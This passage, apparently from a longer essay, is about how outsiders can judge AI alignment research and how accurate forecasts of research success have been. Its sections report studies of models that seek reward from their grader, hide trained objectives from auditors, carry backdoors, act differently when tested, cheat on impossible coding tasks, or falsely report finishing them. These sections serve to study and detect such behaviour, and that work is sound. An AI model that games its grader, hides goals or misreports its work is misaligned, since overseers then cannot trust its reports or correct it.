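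Nobody can rerun the last decade without this research, so its overall effect will probably stay in dispute. But the case shows how a research program's use by outsiders can mislead someone judging its progress. Companies quickly adopted training from human feedback, and they would have noticed if it had made their products worse. They had no comparable way to tell whether it would make much more capable systems safe.

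### Pleasing the grader

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin.

A language model can learn to aim for high scores from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want.

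To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

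| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the model's instructions, but a capable model might recognize that as a test. They also tried preferences with no moral content, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. The later versions again sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests.

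The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show how an alignment score could improve for a bad reason. If developers punish a model for lying on a test, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn only what this grader punishes. An outside judge could ask the developers to run the same comparison and report how much the model's behavior changes.

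### Finding a planted flaw

Auditors investigate a model for hidden problems of any kind, without relying on a fixed set of questions. To test whether an audit works, researchers can give a model a known flaw and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. A few LIGO physicists did something similar when they planted a fake signal for their colleagues.

Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a model to behave in ways it had learned reward models rate highly, even when users wouldn't want that, and to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

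Four teams and one model are too few to show which kind of access mattered most. Searching the training data helped a lot, but Marks (2025) points out in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that some of the training documents more or less stated what was wrong with the model. The training data might not describe a flaw that arose naturally. Still, the result is a good reason to ask what an outside auditor was allowed to see before trusting a report that found no problems.

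These experiments also require a lot of labor. Marks estimated that building the flawed model took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though he thought he could build another in 1.5 to 3 months. Human auditors can investigate the model only once, because afterwards they know what its flaw is. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do audits, and researchers can run these agents many times with different tools.

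Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested this on a larger scale. They planted 14 flaws, such as flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country. For each flaw, they trained some models on conversations that showed the behavior and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave them 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

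| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool meant to push the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated test program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an agent could sometimes name a common flaw like flattery without examining the model. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded in 87% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Some tools produced good clues that the agent didn't use, couldn't separate from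 noise or failed to turn into a correct guess.

The models in *AuditBench* rarely disclose their hidden behaviors when asked. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows how much auditors still rely on a model's own statements. The researchers planted biases about race, gender and age in models for a medical setting. An auditing agent limited to conversation did much better on models that openly disclosed their bias (correlation 0.79). Such an agent would probably do worst on a model that had learned not to disclose its bias, which is the kind developers most need to catch.

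### A number to improve

Marks wants the field to measure progress by the success rate of auditing agents. Auditing researchers would build tools that raise this rate on a standard set of flawed models, an approach somewhat like the common task method in speech recognition. He argues that without such a measure, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and a few prominent people decide what counts as progress. An outside judge then has to rely on those people.

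Ngo objected that great science produces new ideas whose value nobody can measure on the old scale. He wrote that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. He was happy for junior researchers to disagree and pursue their own ideas.

Marks agreed that a bad measure is worse than none, but said Ngo had not explained what was wrong with this one. He also argued that people with a real insight can usually do something others can't, as physicists showed with the atomic bomb in 1945.

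Two other researchers offered more specific criticisms. Ryan Greenblatt worried that planted flaws are too unlike the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at concealing information, so auditors can learn a lot by testing their behavior, but he didn't expect such tests to work on the models that worried him most. Fabien Roger expected most tools to reveal a given flaw either almost always or almost never, so he thought a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 60% would matter much less than a tool that catches a flaw all the others miss.

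*AuditBench*, which appeared six months later, gives Greenblatt's criticism some support. Tools that helped on the easier models often made results worse on the harder ones, so the average success rate depends on how many easy models the set contains. The evidence on Roger's prediction is less clear. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a flaw related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. The lower figure may not be a counterexample, because those audits covered four different models and the agent may have caught one of them nearly every time.

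Ngo's objection is stronger as advice to researchers than to funders. A funder who can't evaluate new ideas needs an external check, and a success rate on flaws chosen by outsiders is harder to fake than a persuasive paper. But that rate is only a proxy until someone shows that auditors who find planted flaws also find natural ones. Marks suggests testing auditors on models whose flaws were discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. The auditing agent would have to be a model whose training data didn't cover the case.

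### Proving that something won't happen

Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment researchers have the harder job of showing that a system won't do something, even rarely or when people try to provoke it. No finite set of tests can settle this for a general-purpose system, because the situations it might meet are practically unlimited.

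Tests can still set a limit on how common failures are. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ each time, and it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still plausibly have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If people used it for 10 million tasks a day, it could fail 10,000 times a day.

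Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight, to show this by testing alone, so they rely on detailed knowledge of how parts fail and on long safety records. Navaie uses the aviation figure as an analogy rather than a target, since alignment researchers don't have that knowledge or those records.

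The rule also works only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet later. Suppose 1% of real use differs from anything in the tests, and the model might always fail there. The limit on the overall failure rate is then roughly

$$\frac{3}{n} + 0.01$$

That is about 1.1% with 3,000 tests and still just over 1% with 3 million, because more tests of the same kind can't reduce the second term.

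Tests can understate how often a model will misbehave in use. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it misbehave only when a certain phrase appeared. The usual alignment training did not remove the backdoor, and random tests would almost never contain the phrase. Attackers, however, deliberately search for rare failures. The tests may also not be independent. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than the original 30, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate near 10%.

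The biggest change comes when developers build a more capable model. The new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, so the old model's lack of recorded failures doesn't strictly limit how often the new one might fail. Nobody can safely test the most dangerous abilities under real conditions.

Developers often respond by adding several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all ten fail once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate stays at 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them would fail under the same conditions. A less reliable safeguard may therefore add more protection if it fails in different situations from the others.

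Independent checks would help, but they seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none whose central claim had been replicated or tested by outsiders. From this sample, he calculated an upper limit of 27.8% for how common such checks are. This was a pilot study, and he rated all the papers himself.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of alignment research. Some developers plan to have each generation of models do much of the checking of the next. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no model is trying to sabotage the work.

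Their argument applies mainly to tasks where people can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Anyone can check a proof by computer, but it is much harder to judge how much an experiment on a small model shows about a larger one. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those people don't notice. The AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it was being tested.

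In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment they may become apparent only after a company has released a dangerous system.

AI can also produce a large number of papers that all share one weakness. Suppose each paper has an 80% chance of a favorable result if the next model is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. Ten independent favorable papers would multiply the odds that the model is safe by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, each paper has an 80% chance of a favorable result whether or not the model is safe. The ten papers then multiply the odds by only

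$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.8 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10}} \approx 5$$

A thousand more papers based on that assumption would not raise this figure above 5. Human researchers share assumptions too, as the amyloid researchers did, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when copies of one model write most of the papers. Their case is mostly theoretical, and they don't measure how often AI-written research misleads reviewers. They suggest measuring this by having one team hide errors in a body of research and counting how many another team catches.

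Models already misreport some of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of its attempts GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

Reviewers can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily. A funder who pays for AI-written safety research could include a few impossible tasks in the work and count how often the model reports finishing them. That check wouldn't catch a model that misjudges what an experiment shows about a more capable system, because the funder doesn't know the right answer either.

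## How accurate forecasts of research success have been

Funders seldom write down their guesses about research as probabilities and check them later. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that assessed MIRI, is an exception. Its staff can attach forecasts to each grant, such as a 70% chance that a group will reach a certain milestone within a year, and later score them as true or false. Prieto (2022) reports in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false.

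| Stated chance | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The forecasts are well calibrated except in the last row, which contains only eight. Three of those eight events did not happen. Even with so few forecasts, three or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time if each event had a 95% chance. The staff were probably overconfident when they felt almost certain, unless the three misses had a common cause.

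Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.217. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.250, whatever happened. The Brier score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

$$0.217 \approx 0.004 - 0.037 + 0.250$$

The uncertainty part depends only on what share of the events happened, and is 0.250 here because about half did. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and could also have been as high as 0.250. So the staff had a realistic idea of how uncertain they were, but weren't very good at telling which events would happen. They did about as well as someone who picks an answer to each question with 68% confidence and is right 68% of the time. Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes, so more effort might have helped.

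The staff member who made a forecast usually also scored it. If someone gave an ambiguous event a 70% chance and marked it true when an independent scorer would have marked it false, the squared error would fall from 0.49 to 0.09. About 61 such decisions among the 743 forecasts would account for the funder's whole advantage over always forecasting 50%, but nobody knows how many there were.

The record also contains few forecasts about whether research would succeed. Prieto's examples include whether a group would hire staff, whether the funder would want to renew a grant, and whether a trusted expert would think well of the work. Longer-range forecasts were no less accurate, but the staff chose their own questions and may have avoided distant events that seemed hard to predict. Only 13% of the forecasts were about events four or more years away.

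### Will the experiment replicate?

Attempts to repeat published experiments are a better test of forecasts because the results usually arrive within a few years and the forecasters don't judge them.

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) set up prediction markets on attempts to replicate psychology experiments. Researchers got $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if a replication succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of 41 replications, or 71%. A survey of the same researchers before trading was right 58% of the time. But 25 of the 41 replications failed, so someone who always predicted failure would have been right 61% of the time. The traders were too optimistic, since the average price was about 55 cents and only 39% of the replications succeeded.

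In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four projects of this kind, with 103 findings in total. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets were right 73% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing.

Human judgment doesn't seem to predict whether a result will replicate any better than a fairly simple statistical model. Adam Altmejd and colleagues (2019) trained a model on basic facts about the original experiments, such as the sample size, the size of the effect and whether the claim was about one variable or an interaction between two. Its predictions were correct about 70% of the time, and 71% of the time on a new set of experiments. An outside judge can find most of these facts in the original paper. Many of the depression-gene studies would have looked doubtful by these measures, since they claimed interactions between a gene and stress and had only a few hundred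 participants.

Cancer researchers did worse when Daniel Benjamin, David Mandel and Jonathan Kimmelman (2017) asked them to forecast the first six replications in a large project on laboratory studies of cancer. On average, they gave a replication a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant effect, as the original study had. Results were available for five of the six when the paper was published, and none of those five had succeeded. Someone who said 75% for all five would have a Brier score of 0.56, more than twice as bad as always saying 50%.

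A base rate had been available since 2012, when Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies, or 11%. Forecasting an 11% chance of success for each of the five replications would have given a score of about 0.01. But 11% would have been too pessimistic for the project as a whole, because its final results were better than its first ones, and a little under half of the effects held up on a combination of criteria.

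More highly cited researchers made better forecasts, while researchers with more expertise in the specific topic made worse ones. Five results are too few to prove much, but the pattern is a reason not to rely only on the people closest to a program.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Research programs often take decades, and evidence about forecasts that far ahead is much weaker. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned one himself. He found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

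Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year, and people disagree about where a city ends.

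Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, as with the reviewers who called ignition at NIF "highly unlikely." If half of someone's forecasts come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each forecast a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. There is also usually no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show whether the questions were easy. A forecaster can build a good record on easy questions, such as whether the world's population will stay above 5 billion.

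The forecasters had little reason to try hard, since even the best-known studies apparently included no later check of their forecasts. The studies were also seldom designed to show why one method did better than another.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his long study of political experts. He asked questions with fixed answers, such as whether a ruling party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority, so he knew how well random guesses would do. Accuracy fell toward the level of guessing for forecasts of three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005. It is also unclear how much a funder can learn about research from questions about elections and defense budgets.

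### The Dartmouth plan and its critic

Because there are so few good collections of long-range forecasts, much of the argument about them relies on famous cases. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge several of these cases by what people knew at the time.

In 1955 four researchers proposed a two-month summer project on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College, in which ten people would study how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They predicted that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems." The problems turned out to be far harder than the proposal suggested.

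An outside judge would have had good reason to believe the forecast. The four included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, the 701. They divided the problem into parts, described some of the difficulties and pointed to earlier successes. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the forecast would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. One warning sign was that the 701 had only about 9 kilobytes of memory. Anyone who thought such a computer could be intelligent had to assume that most of what the human brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

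In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI researchers to alchemists in a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He described a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade too. His explanation was that people use context to work out what an ambiguous sentence means, and recognize objects without being aware of how they do it, so nobody could just write the rules down for a computer.

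Dreyfus then went too far, suggesting that computers might be near their limit and that further progress would require non-digital machines. Like Pierce and Bodner, he dismissed a goal based on good evidence against one method of reaching it.

A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the analysis, objected that Dreyfus always predicted failure. Someone who does that will sometimes be right without knowing anything. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus's later record didn't matter, because the 1965 report had been right for mostly the right reasons, and the question was how anyone could have recognized that. The commenter is right that one success doesn't make Dreyfus a good forecaster, but people can assess an argument without relying on its author's record.

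In an earlier study of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) expected to find that the field had been right to ignore Dreyfus, but he changed his mind after reading Dreyfus's report. AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and when they did, they often misrepresented its claims in ways that a reader with no knowledge of computers could detect by checking the original. Muehlhauser admits that he can't be sure he would have found the report convincing in 1965, without knowing what happened next.

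### What early AI researchers expected

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. But some of the quotations that make the first AI researchers look uniformly reckless are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying so.

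In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said it would take longer. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer of 50 years was longer than the median in almost all surveys since. The survey seems to have offered only five options, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50.

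Michie's survey may differ so much from the quotations because it included people whether or not they had anything exciting to announce. Researchers who expect an imminent breakthrough talk about it more, and journalists are more likely to quote them. A funder who judges a field's expectations by its most quoted members will usually overestimate its optimism.

The same problem affects collections of published forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 26 years compared with 27. More than a third of all the predictions, whenever they were made, put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. But Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in this collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of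 futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012, so the collection doesn't show what most AI researchers believed.

### When forecasters expected too little

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time got about 7% right. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50%.

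In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Participants predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had been far too cautious. The experts had put the chance of this happening by then at about 9%, and the superforecasters, despite being the more skilled forecasters, had put it at about 2%.

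Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 questions from a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. The forecasters expected too little progress on standard tests of AI ability, and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. These errors largely canceled out, so the forecasts showed no bias on average. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, such as one on supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

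The largest recent surprise came in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked 339 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

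Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Someone who looked only at the median would have missed that a sizable minority expected much faster progress.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the event. In mid-2026 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) put the median date for solving a Millennium problem at December 2035, but the question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't count, since a person worked on it with the models. The date was also weak evidence because only 17 people had made forecasts.

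### Thirty-two problems in six months

The famous proof was one of many, which makes it less likely to have been a fluke. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

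Two earlier studies show what a forecaster would have expected from history. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them remain unsolved after a century. The chance that such a conjecture falls within six months is then

$$1 - 2^{-0.5/100} \approx 0.35\%$$

Among 100 problems, that is about one resolution every year and a half.

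The other study, a post on the blog Measure is unceasing titled *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (2023), applied the rule to 206 mathematical conjectures. If nobody has solved a problem in $n$ years, the rule gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ that someone will solve it in the next year, so a conjecture that has been open for 98 years gets 1%. The post gave a 90% chance that mathematicians would resolve between 6 and 16 of the conjectures in three years, or roughly 1% of them every six months.

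The three lists contain different problems, so the comparison is rough, but no reasonable adjustment would explain the difference between one and 32. Both rules assume that mathematicians will keep solving problems at about the same rate. The range of 6 to 16 also assumes that conjectures are solved independently, although a new tool that solves one may solve dozens. A base rate is still a good starting point, but a forecaster should also ask whether research methods are about to change.

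The successes didn't make individual problems easy to forecast. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 problems in a single day in October, after trying about 4,000. Its model had fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those it tried. A forecaster who knew in advance that the model would solve more than 200 problems would still have had to predict that it would probably fail on any given one.

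In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues distinguished goals that mostly take money and labor, which project managers can often estimate quite well, from goals that require a new idea, which are much harder to forecast. As an example of the second kind, they asked how anyone would predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. The distinction is useful, but a goal can move from one group to the other. Once AI systems could produce new mathematical ideas, a company could work on thousands of problems by paying for more computing.

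### How long alignment might take

Estimates for alignment have the same weaknesses as the old long-range forecasts, and there is also no agreement on what counts as success. Three examples show the assumptions behind these estimates.

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety. They estimated when AI with general human-level ability would arrive and when someone would solve alignment. Very few had ever thought about the second question, and those who answered it gave no date later than 2037. The organizers took 2037 as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. They compared this curve with a public forecast for human-level AI and calculated a 59% chance that alignment would be solved first.

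The figure is precise, but it is based on little information. A few people supplied the middle of the curve, and the organizers, who called the date optimistic, chose its width. Their calculation also treated the two dates as unrelated, which one reader pointed out is very unlikely. For instance, more capable AI might speed up alignment research, while serious alignment failures might lead governments to delay more capable AI.

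The organizers suggested scoring such forecasts by having fifteen recognized experts judge a proposed solution. The solution would count if the experts were confident enough, on average, that it would make advanced AI good for people. This would settle whether the forecast had come true, but only according to the experts' opinion. If they all shared a mistaken assumption, the forecast could count as correct while the problem remained.

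In July 2023, OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It announced a team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use many copies of it. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

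The July 2027 deadline for OpenAI's alignment goal has not passed yet. OpenAI took the unusual step of saying what would count as success, which was a solution that convinced the machine learning and safety community. Outsiders can therefore score the result at least roughly, though OpenAI didn't say how many people had to be convinced. It also didn't give a probability of reaching the goal, much as Anthropic didn't for its 2027 interpretability target. If OpenAI misses the deadline, as now looks very likely, outsiders will learn little about how hard alignment is, because the company broke up the team after less than a year.

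An estimate from early 2026 compared the person-years spent on alignment with those spent on two finished projects. Making steam engines reasonably safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and landing on the moon took about 3.5 million, including earlier work on rockets. People had put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into alignment since 2001. The author, who had followed the field since 2009, guessed that the work was 10% to 20% done and concluded that alignment was probably harder than steam engine safety but easier than the moon landing.

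The most important number, the share of the work already done, was the author's own guess. If the effort so far is about 10,000 person-years, that guess puts the whole job at 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. The full range of inputs gives 18,000 to 270,000. Most of the figures for past effort came from chatbots, which disagreed about alignment.

Person-years can also be a poor measure of progress. The years linguists spent writing translation rules contributed little to the statistical systems that eventually worked. The author acknowledged that much of the effort on alignment so far may similarly not count toward the total if alignment needs a fundamentally new idea, as many people think the P versus NP problem in computer science does.

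Nobody can score the guess of 10% to 20% until the work is finished and people agree that it is. Even then, the score may depend on how they count work done by AI systems. If AI systems do most of the remaining research, as they recently did on many problems in mathematics, the number of person-years could be far lower than the estimate even if alignment was no easier than the author thought.
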